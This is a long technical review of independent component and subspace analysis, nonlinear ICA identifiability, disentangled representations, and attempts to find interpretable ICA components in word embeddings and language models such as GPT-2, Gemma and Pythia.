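Theis's algorithm first searches for one-dimensional components and then groups them, although the ICA model is false for data that contain irreducible groups. Theis ran three ICA algorithms 100 times on mixtures of a two-dimensional irreducible group and a single source. None of them recovered the original mixing matrix in any run, as expected when the basis within the group is arbitrary. FastICA also failed to separate the group from the single source, but JADE and extended infomax succeeded, so only the sorting of their outputs remained.

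The conditions under which this works are the subject of Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*. Let u₁, …, u_d be the coordinates of one group. The theorem assumes that

H(w₁u₁ + … + w_d u_d) ≥ w₁²H(u₁) + … + w_d²H(u_d)

for all weights whose squares add up to 1. In words, mixing the coordinates must not bring the entropy below the weighted average of their separate entropies. This always holds for independent variables, so it is a real restriction only within a group, where the coordinates are dependent.

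The proof starts from the fact that, after whitening, each output yᵢ is a weighted sum of the true coordinates sⱼ, with squared weights that add up to 1. Applying the inequality first between groups and then within them shows that H(yᵢ) is at least the weighted average of the entropies H(sⱼ), using the squared weights. Because the weights form a rotation matrix, the squared weights of each coordinate across the outputs also add up to 1, so the sum of the output entropies is at least the sum of the H(sⱼ). The true coordinates therefore minimize the ICA objective, and it is enough to run ICA and search for the best grouping of its outputs.

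The condition has to hold for only one orthonormal basis of each group, since the choice of basis within a group is arbitrary. Spherically symmetric groups, such as the hue circle, satisfy it with equality because the readings have the same distribution along every direction. ICA will return arbitrary axes for the hue circle, but they can still lie in the correct plane. Elliptical groups also qualify because whitening makes them spherical. A two-dimensional group satisfies the condition if a quarter-turn leaves its density unchanged.

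A uniform distribution over an equilateral triangle fails the condition. Its projection onto any direction has a triangular density, whose entropy is lower the narrower the triangle is in that direction. The triangle is narrowest along its three altitudes, which are 60 degrees apart. An orthonormal basis can contain at most one of these directions, so some mixture of the two coordinates always has too little entropy to satisfy the inequality. ICA might still find the right plane, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

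The theorem also does not establish how easily an algorithm can find the lowest value, or how easily it can then find the best grouping. There are 945 ways to divide ten outputs into pairs, and more than 650 million ways to divide twenty. Even so, Szabó and colleagues report that simple ICA followed by a search over groupings sometimes gave better results than algorithms designed for ISA. But for methods that use only second-order statistics, Lahat proves in *Second order multidimensional independent component analysis* that fitting one-dimensional components and then clustering them gives a larger mean squared error than the optimal multidimensional separation.

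### Dependence between neighbours

In ISA, two components either belong to the same group or are independent. In *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001) instead place the components on a line or grid and let dependence fade with distance, so each component depends on its neighbours but not on components far away.

The dependence they allow is a correlation between energies, the squares of the components. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent variables with mean zero and variance 1, let σ be a nonnegative variable independent of both, and set s₁ = σz₁ and s₂ = σz₂. Then s₁ and s₂ are uncorrelated, because their signs are independent. The covariance of their squares equals the variance of σ², so the two components tend to be large on the same inputs. The shared switch of the previous section is an extreme case. If each component is scaled to have a variance of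 1, σ² is 10 on one input in ten and 0 on the rest, and the covariance of the squares is 9.

A shared σ also gives each component heavy tails, so ICA can return such components even though they are dependent. If the zᵢ are Gaussian, the excess kurtosis of each component is three times the variance of σ².

In the full model every component has its own σᵢ, which depends on a weighted sum of hidden variables in its neighbourhood. A function h(i, j) gives the weights, for instance 1 if two components are at most m steps apart and 0 otherwise. Neighbours share many of the hidden variables, so their energies are correlated, while components whose neighbourhoods do not overlap are independent. The exact likelihood contains an integral that nobody can compute in practice, so Hyvärinen and colleagues maximise an approximation:

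E[G(e₁)] + … + E[G(eₙ)] + log |det B|, with eⱼ = Σᵢ h(i, j)(bᵢ·x)².

Here G serves as the log density. This is the ISA likelihood with overlapping groups, one centred on each component. If every neighbourhood contains only its own component, the model reduces to ordinary ICA.

On the same kind of image patches, Hyvärinen and Hoyer used neighbourhoods of 3 × 3 components on a grid whose opposite edges join. Neighbouring components had similar orientations, stripe widths and positions but very different phases, so each neighbourhood behaved much like one of the earlier groups of four. The map avoids sharp boundaries between groups. But Hyvärinen and Hoyer fixed the grid and the neighbourhood size in advance, and learning determined only which components ended up side by side, so the map can't show how many dimensions a unit has.

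### Irreducible features in language models

Researchers who study language models met the same question when many of them assumed that every feature is a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature of d dimensions as a function that assigns a vector of d numbers to some of the possible inputs, and call the feature active on those inputs. The feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates divide into two parts a and b that meet at least one of two conditions:

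- a and b are independent, in which case the feature is separable. The latitude and longitude of a place might be an example.
- The distribution is a mixture of two that do not overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions because b is zero throughout. A code for dog breeds that gives each breed its own direction is a mixture, since only one breed is active at a time.

ISA has no counterpart to the condition on mixtures in the definition by Engels and colleagues. Two features that never occur together are strongly dependent, because whenever one is nonzero the other must be zero. Their joint distribution is a cross in the plane, and ISA treats the plane as a single subspace. Most people would rather say that there are two features, as there are under the definition by Engels and colleagues. This matters for text, where a word for one breed, city or programming language usually rules out a word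 for another at the same position.

The two definitions also differ in less obvious ways. Engels and colleagues consider only the inputs on which a feature is active. With the shared switch, ISA puts the two values in one group because they are dependent across all inputs, but they are independent on the inputs where the switch is on, so Engels and colleagues would call the feature separable. Their definition also allows only rotations, while ISA allows any invertible linear map. If two independent non-Gaussian sources have writing directions 45 degrees apart, ISA would split their plane, but the plane fails the separability test unless it is whitened first, because no orthogonal pair of readings is independent.

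Real data rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues turned them into two scores for a cloud of points in a plane. The separability index is the mutual information between the two coordinates, minimized over rotations. It is zero for independent parts and higher when the plane is harder to split. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around a single line. For the cross formed by two equally common features, at least half of the points lie on one line. If the seven days of the week are equally common and sit at the corners of a regular heptagon, a narrow band can hold only two of the seven. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

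To find candidates, they used sparse autoencoders. Two dictionary entries are enough to span a circle, but both would then have to be active on most inputs. The penalty on activity makes it cheaper to have many entries that point to different places on the circle, each active alone or nearly so. Nearby entries have similar directions, so clustering the dictionary by cosine similarity can gather them up. Engels and colleagues then rebuilt each representation from the entries of one cluster and looked at the result in planes chosen by PCA. (Neighbor distance minimization, a more recent method, looks for subspaces in the representations themselves.)

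In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, they found clusters in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lay in order around circles. Mistral 7B, a larger model, had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third PCA directions, because the first tracked the strength of the activation, so the overall shape was closer to a cone. When they ranked 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by a combination of the two scores, the weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. They had already picked out these clusters by eye, so the ranking is better evidence that the scores work than that models contain many such features. They could not explain why they had not found more features they could interpret.

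The scores describe only the distribution of the points. To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then changed the starting day inside the model. They fitted a plane in which the days formed a circle, moved the representation to the point for another day, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the day's whole representation did.

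Averaging out the rest of the representation shows that the circle is enough to convey the day of the week, but not that the model normally relies on the circle alone. Engels and colleagues averaged out the rest because it might hold a backup copy of the day. They also repeated the experiment with the plane from the sparse autoencoder, which they had found without using labels or any of these questions. At layer 8 of Mistral, where they had trained the autoencoder, this plane worked slightly less well than the fitted plane. But it was more robust to a change of layer. When they used both layer-8 planes at layer 6, the autoencoder plane still worked, while the fitted plane had almost no effect.

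The circle may also represent time as a continuous quantity. In Mistral, the phrase "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday than "Monday" does, and "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday. GPT-2 has clear circles for days and months but correctly answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions and 10 of the 144 month questions.

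## Does independence identify features when the mixing is nonlinear?

Comon's theorem and the uniqueness results for subspaces assume linear mixing. But the mapping from the contents of a scene to pixels is nonlinear, and so are the network layers that map pixels to a representation. Nonlinear ICA therefore replaces x = As with x = f(s), where f can be any smooth, invertible function.

We can't expect to recover the sources as precisely as in the linear case. If s₁ and s₂ are independent, so are s₁³ and s₂, so independence can't determine the scale on which we measure a source. Gresele (2023), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, accepts this ambiguity and the ambiguity in the order of the sources, because neither mixes one source with another. But independence alone doesn't identify the sources even up to these two ambiguities.

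### How to make any data independent

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that if f is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many solutions. They followed this with a journal paper in 1999. The argument uses a construction that goes back to Darmois. The distribution function of a variable gives the probability that it is at most a certain value, and passing a continuous variable through its own distribution function makes it uniform between 0 and 1. For two observed variables, let

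y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁) and y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

For any fixed value of x₁, y₂ is uniform between 0 and 1, so knowing x₁ gives no information about y₂. The two outputs are therefore independent and uniform, whatever the data. With more variables, we condition each one on all the earlier ones.

We can apply this to the earlier mixture x = (s₁ + s₂, s₂), with both sources uniform between 0 and 1. When s₁ + s₂ is at most 1, the outputs are

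y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)²/2 and y₂ = s₂/(s₁ + s₂).

The first output, y₁, depends on the total s₁ + s₂, and the second, y₂, is s₂'s share of that total. If s₁ rises from 0.2 to 0.4 while s₂ stays at 0.2, y₁ rises from 0.08 to 0.18 and y₂ falls from 0.5 to 0.33. Both outputs mix the sources, yet they are exactly independent. If we start with x₂ instead of x₁, the same construction happens to return s₂ and s₁, but we can't use independence to choose between the two orders because the outputs are independent either way.

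Linear ICA would find the sources in this example because they are not Gaussian, but non-Gaussianity doesn't help once we allow nonlinear readouts. Since y₁ depends only on x₁, we could treat any observed variable as an independent component, which Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) call absurd in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*.

Gresele points out that the construction works even when no independent sources generated the data. If a linear method fails to find independent outputs, that is at least evidence against the ICA model. A nonlinear method that is flexible enough can always find independent outputs, so finding them is not evidence that independent sources exist.

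Knowing the exact distribution of the sources doesn't identify them either. We can turn each source into a Gaussian variable, rotate the result and then reverse the first step. With uniform sources and a rotation of 45 degrees, the pair (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, 0.71) and finally (0.76, 0.76). The new variables have the same joint distribution as the sources, and every other angle gives another solution. Gresele extends the argument to dependent sources, which we can first make independent with Darmois's construction.

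### Disentanglement without labels

Machine learning researchers met this problem when trying to learn disentangled representations, in which each coordinate depends on a single source. Many used variational autoencoders (VAEs). The encoder of a VAE turns an input into a distribution over codes, and the decoder reconstructs the input from a code drawn from that distribution. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises distributions that differ from a fixed prior, usually a set of independent Gaussians. The β-VAE multiplies this penalty by a factor β greater than 1, while the β-TCVAE penalises the total correlation of the code more heavily.

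Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that unsupervised learning of disentangled representations is impossible without further assumptions (*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, 2018). If z consists of two or more independent sources and has a density, there are infinitely many invertible maps f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, even though every entry of f(z) depends on every source. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), states this dependence as the condition that all derivatives of f are nonzero.

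If a decoder g generates the data from z, then a second decoder that undoes f and then applies g generates the same data from f(z). A code that is disentangled with respect to one set of sources, z or f(z), is entangled with respect to the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even unlimited data is not enough to tell which set is the right one.

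They also tested six methods on seven datasets, using six measures of disentanglement and training more than 12,000 models. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They found no evidence that the methods could reliably learn disentangled representations without labels, and they could not confirm that disentanglement helped with later tasks, such as by reducing the number of training examples needed. The theorem could explain the effect of the seed, because when very different codes fit equally well, the starting point can determine which one training reaches. But imperfect training can also make results depend on the seed, so the experiment doesn't show that non-identifiability was the cause.

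The theorem covers arbitrary datasets, but real ones have more structure. In a longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello and his co-authors say that disentanglement may still be possible in practice, but would require a model biased towards certain solutions and data for which those solutions are the true ones.

### Observing something that changes the sources

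Another observed variable, such as time, can supply the missing information. Suppose two Gaussian sources both have variance 1 in the first half of a recording, and one has variance 4 in the second half. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives outputs that are independent in the first half but have a covariance of 1.5 in absolute value in the second. Requiring independence in both halves therefore rules out that rotation.

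Let u be the observed variable, such as a time index or a class label. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) gives the shared assumption of these methods as

p(s | u) = p(s₁ | u) p(s₂ | u) … p(sₙ | u).

This is conditional independence. The sources may still be dependent overall, like the two values behind the shared switch.

Khemakhem, Kingma, Monti and Hyvärinen used this assumption in the identifiable VAE. Each of the n sources has k statistics, such as its value and its square, and T(s) lists all nk of them. The log density of the sources given u is λ(u)·T(s), plus a term for each source that doesn't depend on u and a normalizing constant that does. The weights λ(u) determine how u changes the distribution.

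Now suppose that two such models, with sources s and s̃, both give the correct distribution of x for every u. The log density of x also includes a term for how f stretches space, but this term is the same for every u. If we subtract the log density at a reference value u₀, it cancels, which leaves

(λ(u) − λ(u₀))·T(s) = (λ̃(u) − λ̃(u₀))·T̃(s̃) + c(u).

If the differences λ(u) − λ(u₀) are linearly independent for nk values of u, we can solve these equations for T(s). The statistics of one model's sources are then a linear function of the other's. For ten sources whose means and variances both change, this takes 21 values of u, including u₀.

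Removing the remaining linear mixing requires more conditions. If u only shifts the means of Gaussian sources with variance 1, any rotation of the sources also has independent components given u. When u changes both the mean and the variance, smoothness conditions on f are enough to recover the sources up to their order and a separate transformation of each one.

Time is often the most convenient choice of u. Hyvärinen notes in his list of publications that the 1999 result applies only to data with no temporal structure. According to *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (2020), Hyvärinen and Morioka published the first fully rigorous proof that a nonlinear ICA model is identifiable in 2016. Their method relies on sources whose distributions change over time, while their 2017 method uses each source's dependence on its own past.

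The 2018 framework of Hyvärinen and colleagues includes both. They train a classifier to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs in which u has been shuffled. The best possible classifier computes the log odds

log p(x | u) − log p(x) = log p(s₁ | u) + … + log p(sₙ | u) − log p(s),

where the stretching term has again cancelled. Apart from the last term, which doesn't involve u, this is a sum with one term per source. If the classifier has the same form and u changes the sources in enough different ways, its internal features must match the sources. A second view of the same sources can also play the role of u, such as a different mixture with some noise added to each source. Gresele describes a method that learns to tell matched views from shuffled ones.

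For a language model, u could be the topic or language of a document. It can't be the whole input, because the input fully determines the representation, leaving no variation to separate. We would also have to assume that the sources are independent within each topic or language, and we can't check that without knowing the sources.

### Subspaces and the choice of prior

The same approach works for nonlinear ISA if the groups of sources are independent given u. The classifier's log odds then have one term per group. But any invertible change of coordinates within a group, even a nonlinear one, leaves the groups independent, so we can at most recover each group as a whole. A hue circle might be recovered as a distorted loop, on which neither angles nor distances have a fixed meaning.

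Stühmer, Turner and Nowozin (2019), in *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, tried to find subspaces without an extra variable. They see a contradiction in the standard VAE, whose Gaussian prior favors no particular set of axes, since the decoder can compensate for any rotation.

They also argue that the training objective favours orthogonal components. Suppose x = s₁(1, 0) + s₂(1, 1) plus noise, where the sources and noise are Gaussian with variance 1. The sources are independent across inputs, but given x their correlation is about −0.41, because a larger contribution from s₁ leaves less of x for s₂ to explain. For orthogonal writing directions this correlation is zero. The usual VAE encoder can only represent zero correlation given x, and training penalises the mismatch, which pushes the decoder towards orthogonal directions.

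A larger β increases this bias because it keeps the encoder's distributions closer to the independent prior. In a small ICA example, Stühmer and colleagues started training from the true components. With β = 1, the learned components became more orthogonal than the true ones. With β = 5, the model dropped one component and made the other two orthogonal, so the result was disentangled but did not match the true components.

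Their alternative, the ISA-VAE, changes the prior. In its simplest form, the density of the code is proportional to

exp(−(‖z₁‖^p + ‖z₂‖^p + …)/c),

where ‖zⱼ‖ is the length of the part of the code in group j and c sets the scale. This makes the groups independent. For p = 2 the density is Gaussian, and for p = 1 it is the density that Hyvärinen and Hoyer assumed for their groups of image filters. Other values of p remove the freedom to rotate one group into another, and different measures of length can also fix the axes within a group.

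The prior can determine which axes we find, though. In dSprites, a dataset of images of simple shapes, the shapes' positions fill a square. Stühmer and colleagues explain that a light-tailed prior favours the horizontal and vertical coordinates, while a heavy-tailed one favours the diagonals. They ran 1,280 experiments and report that their prior significantly eased the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and disentanglement.

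The ISA-VAE paper also argues that Locatello's proof applies only to priors that are independent in every dimension, which its own prior is not. This is true of the theorem as stated, but Gresele extends it to dependent sources. If the decoder can be any smooth function, no fixed prior is enough to identify the features, so any success of the ISA-VAE must depend partly on limits on the decoder or its training.

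### Restricting the mixing function

Linear ICA gets its identifiability from restricting the mixing to linear functions. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA with Unconditional Priors* considers weaker restrictions, such as requiring that small changes in different sources always move the data in perpendicular directions. Under assumptions of this kind, independent sources are identifiable without an extra variable, up to their order and a transformation of each. Orthogonality helps here because the true mixing is assumed to have it. If the sources' true effects are not perpendicular, a method that imposes orthogonality has the same problem as the β-VAE.

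Training on a task may also limit what a network can learn. Klindt and colleagues discuss a theorem by Reizinger and others that applies when the data come from clusters of sources on a sphere. If a classifier reaches the lowest possible loss on such data, its representation is a linear function of the sources. But the theorem requires as many dimensions as sources, which excludes superposition. Klindt and colleagues also acknowledge that dense sources on a sphere differ from the sparse ones they hope to recover.

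### When two models agree

Trained networks often have similar representations, but this does not by itself show that they have found the true sources. Gresele illustrates this with two listeners, Alice and Bob, who each try to separate the same mixture of voices and may arrive at the same wrong answer.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, turn this distinction into definitions. Let f and f′ be the representations computed by any two models that minimise the expected loss. The representation is statistically ε-nearly identifiable, up to a class of transformations such as rotations, if some h in the class satisfies

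‖f(x) − h(f′(x))‖ ≤ ε for almost every input x.

Structural near-identifiability compares a model with the true sources instead of with a second model. If u(x) is now the vector of true sources for input x, some h must satisfy ‖h(f(x)) − u(x)‖ ≤ ε. Models that are all close to the truth are also close to one another, but models that are close to one another may all be far from the truth.

An earlier result by Roeder and others covers the last layer of a language model. The difference between the log probabilities of tokens y and y₀ is η(x)·(t(y) − t(y₀)), where η(x) is the last representation and t(y) is the output vector of token y. If two models give the same probabilities and the output vectors point in enough different directions, then one model's η is a linear function of the other's, much as with the identifiable VAE.

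Nelson and colleagues extend this to earlier layers, which reach the output through a nonlinear function g. They assume that g is smooth and invertible, and that the representations fill a convex region. They also assume that g changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction. If two models have the same output, we can pass from one representation to the other by applying one model's g and inverting the other's. This path changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)², and a map that nearly preserves distances must be close to a rigid motion, meaning a rotation, reflection or shift. The representations therefore agree up to a rigid motion, with an error of at most

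ε = c√(2L + L²)Δ,

where Δ is the largest distance between any two representations and c depends only on the dimension.

The limit on distances rules out stretching that we could otherwise compensate for by adjusting the next layer's weights, but it is very strict. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, so if g changes distances by up to 1%, the theorem permits an error of about 2.7 times Δ. The error is smaller than Δ only if L is below about 0.0014, and c does not shrink in higher dimensions. A property that later layers ignore would also violate the assumption that g is invertible. For real networks, the theorem suggests what kind of agreement to look for but does not guarantee it.

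The next theorem adds linear ICA. If two representations agree up to a linear map with a small error, whitening reduces the difference between them to a rotation, and ICA reduces that to the order and signs of the components. It is enough for the ICA objective to have a well-defined best set of directions, even if the representation doesn't consist of independent sources. A hue circle has no such set. Agreement after ICA may therefore mean only that two models have the same most non-Gaussian directions.

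Nelson and colleagues need more assumptions to recover the true sources. The sources must be independent and non-Gaussian, the model must reconstruct its inputs perfectly, and the process that generates the data must nearly preserve small distances. Their example of such a process is a white square moving across a black image, where a small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is.

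### What the experiments support

Nelson and colleagues admit that the limit on distances is difficult to test directly, so they mostly test its consequences. In one experiment they trained pairs of small autoencoders on handwritten digits and varied how close each network was to linear. The less the decoders distorted distances, the better the pairs agreed once aligned by a rigid motion. The autoencoders did not reconstruct the digits perfectly, so they could agree without meeting the conditions for recovering the true features.

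They also compared pairs of existing models trained separately on the same data. The table gives the average distance between the two models' representations of the same input, as a fraction of the largest distance between representations. Pythia is a language model, ResNet is an image classifier, and a masked autoencoder is trained to fill in hidden parts of its input.

| Pair of models | Order and sign only | Best rigid motion | Best linear map | ICA, then order and sign |
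|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

The rigid and linear maps were fitted to matching inputs, whereas ICA ran on each model separately. For Pythia, ICA achieved 25% of the best rigid motion's improvement, compared with 59% for the first pair of masked autoencoders. Even the best linear map left a considerable error for Pythia. Pythia and ResNet were tested only at the layer before the output, so these results don't test the new theorem for the middle layers of a language model. All the comparisons used the models' training data.

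Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to ordinary autoencoders' codes for images with known sources, and measured modularity, the degree to which each coordinate encodes only one source. ICA raised average modularity across four datasets from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the β-VAE. On Shapes3D, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, modularity rose from 0.34 to 0.79, but on photographs of a robot arm it rose only from 0.42 to 0.44. An autoencoder restricted to discrete codes scored higher on both, at 0.95 and 0.61. Nelson and colleagues used the known sources to choose the training settings, which is impossible when the sources are unknown.

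The last experiment used OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. Nelson and colleagues trained decision trees to tell whether a gene had been altered, then tested them on plates of cells not used in training. The score was the probability that a tree ranks an altered sample above an unaltered one. For the gene EIF3H it was 0.682 with the original representation, 0.724 after whitening and 0.749 after ICA. A random rotation of the whitened data scored 0.725, so the gain over whitening came from the specific axes ICA found. ICA gave the best score for all six genes, although its margin over whitening was small for PLK1 (0.815 against 0.811). Decision trees split on one coordinate at a time, so they benefit when the relevant information lies along a few axes. Those axes need not be the true biological factors, which are unknown for these images.

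## Are independent components interpretable in practice?

Axes that help a decision tree should also help a person interpret a representation, but a theorem can't guarantee that the person will recognise what each axis stands for. Researchers have therefore inspected components one by one, first in images, then in word vectors and recently in language models.

In *The "independent components" of natural scenes are edge filters* (1997), Bell and Sejnowski found components that respond to boundaries between light and dark. These filters resemble the striped patterns that Hyvärinen and Hoyer later sorted into groups. We can check such a component by displaying it as a picture. A direction in a model of text can't be displayed this way, so we have to infer its meaning from the words or passages on which its readings are large, and these may have several things in common.

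### Grammar from neighbouring words

*WordICA* (Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen, 2010) applied ICA to counts of how often words appear next to each other. It compared ICA with singular value decomposition (SVD), a matrix factorisation that gives the same directions as PCA when the data are centred. FastICA rotated the SVD features, so both sets of features contained the same information and differed only in their axes.

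In their first experiment, Honkela and colleagues analyzed 100 words from a mailing list's e-mails. For each word, they counted how often each of 2,000 common words came immediately after it, took logarithms and extracted ten components. One component was largest for "will", "can", "may", "should", "would" and "must", and another for "their", "our", "your" and "my". Singular nouns such as "model" shared a component, and "psychology" and "neuroscience" also had large values on a second one for fields of science. Other components were less clean, including one that combined "or" and "and" with "is", "have" and "use". Honkela and colleagues attribute this combination to having only ten components for 100 words.

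They then analysed 10,000 words from Project Gutenberg books totalling about 22 million words. This time they compared the features with 58 word categories from the Brown corpus, such as adjectives and base forms of verbs. For each pair of categories, they looked for the two features that best told the categories apart. Two features scored well if words in one category had large values only on the first, words in the other had large values only on the second, and words in neither category were close to zero on both. ICA scored clearly higher than SVD whether they extracted 20 features or 80. Honkela and colleagues point out that the two methods perform comparably when all the features are used together, so the benefit of ICA is that single features line up with categories.

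The measure favours ICA to some extent. It penalises words that belong to neither category by their distance from zero, and for most pairs of categories, most words belong to neither. At unit variance, a variable that is zero nine times in ten and Gaussian otherwise has an average distance from zero of 0.25, compared with 0.80 for a Gaussian. Heavy-tailed features would therefore score better on this part of the measure even if they had nothing to do with grammar. The word lists from the first experiment don't have this problem, but Honkela and colleagues judged them by eye.

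### The same axes in different languages

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, ran ICA on 300-dimensional word embeddings, the vectors that a model learns for words. They named each axis after the word with the highest value on it. "Ferrari" had large values on the axes for "cars" and "italian", and "kurosawa" on the axes for "film" and "japanese".

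Yamagiwa and colleagues then ran ICA on embeddings for seven languages, including English, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, each trained on a separate collection of text. They used 50,000 words per language and no translations. To check the result, they then used translations to match each English axis with the axis in another language whose values correlated with it best. Most of the first 100 English axes had a clear counterpart in Spanish, while the PCA axes matched less well. Axes for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals appeared in all seven languages. They also found good matches between the English embeddings and the vectors of BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the surrounding sentence.

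Accidents of a single training run seem unlikely to produce such matches. The figures show the best matches first, though, because Yamagiwa and colleagues sorted the axes by how well they agreed. They sorted the PCA axes the same way, so the comparison is fair, but PCA is easy to beat here because the variances that determine its axes may differ between languages.

Agreement between languages also doesn't show that the top word is a good name for the axis. A word intruder test can help with this. A judge sees several words with high values on a component and one word from elsewhere, and picks the odd one out. If the high-scoring words have no recognisable theme, the judge can only guess. Musil and Mareček automated the judging in *Exploring interpretability of independent components of word embeddings with automated word intruder test* (2024).

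### A poor result on a language model

In 2023, researchers developing sparse autoencoders, which they then called sparse coding, included ICA in a comparison on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They scored features with an automated method from OpenAI. GPT-4 read five passages on which a feature was strongly active and explained what the feature responds to. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the feature's value at every token of ten other passages, five on which the feature was strongly active and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

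The researchers first tested an MLP layer, which processes each token position separately. The sparse features scored higher than single neurons, random directions, PCA and ICA, and neither PCA nor ICA did better than the neurons. In the residual stream, the sparse features' combined score was no higher than that of the individual coordinates. But when the researchers scored the strongly active and the random passages separately, the sparse features beat every baseline on both.

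The comparison was somewhat uneven. The researchers scored between 40 and 150 features per method and weren't sure how they had chosen the ICA components. The sparse features also had a learned threshold that set weak activity to zero. Even without this threshold, the sparse directions did better than neurons and random directions, so it doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Getting FastICA to work on language models

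Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens* that ICA has been underestimated, partly because earlier work relied on off-the-shelf software that works poorly on language models. Their example is the sparse autoencoder researchers' version of FastICA. They also cite evidence that ICA finds interpretable components in other kinds of data, including work by Bell and Sejnowski and by Musil and Mareček.

Liu and Han used ICA mainly because it requires less training than SAEs. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, required 4 to 16 billion training tokens per SAE. Liu and Han fitted ICA to one million residual-stream vectors per layer in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They took these vectors from random token positions in a general collection of documents. They also fitted ICA to each model's token embedding table.

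Ordinary FastICA ran into two problems. First, a few tokens have vectors far longer than the others, which distorts the whitening and the search. Liu and Han therefore divided every vector by its length before centring and whitening, a step they call row normalisation. Second, FastICA normally finishes only when every component has almost stopped moving, so a few slow components can cause it to reject a whole layer. Liu and Han kept this stopping rule where it worked. Otherwise, they accepted a layer once 95% of its components had settled and marked the remaining components as unstable.

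The table shows how many of GPT-2's 12 layers passed with one million vectors.

| Rule for accepting a layer | Original vectors | Vectors divided by their length |
|---|---|---|
| Every component has settled | 2 | 8 |
| At least 95% have settled | 6 | 10 |

Together, the two changes raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and reduced total iterations by 21.5%. When a layer still failed, Liu and Han halved the number of components and tried again, so some layers have fewer components.

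An accepted run has settled, but its components may still be wrong. With only 1,000 normalised vectors, 9 layers passed the strict rule, one more than with a million. GPT-2's vectors have 768 dimensions, so with only 1,000 of them, FastICA can return directions that mostly reflect single inputs. Testing whether the components are stable would require repeated runs on resampled data, as in the ICASSO procedure.

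Row normalisation can also change whether the sources are independent. If x = As, dividing x by its length multiplies every source by the same factor, which varies from input to input, so sources that were independent will generally no longer be exactly independent. Normalisation might equally remove a shared factor that was already there. Liu and Han justify the step by its results, not by the ICA model.

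Liu and Han checked that the components had much higher excess kurtosis than random directions in all three models, as they should if FastICA works. The components also had higher kurtosis than the directions in public SAEs, but that comparison puts SAEs at a disadvantage because Liu and Han took readings along the decoder's directions. These are meant for writing features rather than reading them, so other features could affect the result.

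### Can people label the components?

To test interpretability, Liu and Han randomly selected 50 components that had settled from each model. An annotator read the passages where a component was strongest and proposed a label, then wrote sentences that should activate the component and similar ones that should not. If the component didn't respond as expected, the annotator revised the label. A component's positive and negative sides can mean different things, and the annotators labelled only the side with the strongest example.

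| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Of the 150 components, 142 received a label, 127 of them with high confidence. Some of the tests with matched sentences are convincing. A GPT-2 component labelled "Gaming language" had a value of 21.5 at one token in a sentence about a dragon and a jungler, the highest of any component at that token. In a sentence about a dinner that had the same structure, its value was 0.16 and it ranked 634th. A Gemma component responded when a text referred back to one of two alternatives it had just introduced.

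Many of the labels describe only visible properties of the text. Liu and Han classified 54 components as mainly tied to a particular word or type of word and another 11 as tied to surface form, such as the letter Z. One GPT-2 component, labeled "After", had a value of −22.4 at that word in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework". When the annotator replaced "after" with "when", the value was only −1.0. The label is accurate, and the component shows that ICA can recover information already visible in the text as a single number, but it reveals little about what else the model computes from the text.

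Liu and Han also measured how much preceding text each component needs. They gave the model only the target token, then the last two tokens, and so on up to 11, until the component was again among the 15 strongest with the correct sign. Most components in early layers needed only the token or a short phrase, and components that needed more text became more common in later layers. Those that needed more text tended to have lower excess kurtosis, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. The most non-Gaussian components therefore often have the most obvious triggers, which makes them easier to label from a few examples.

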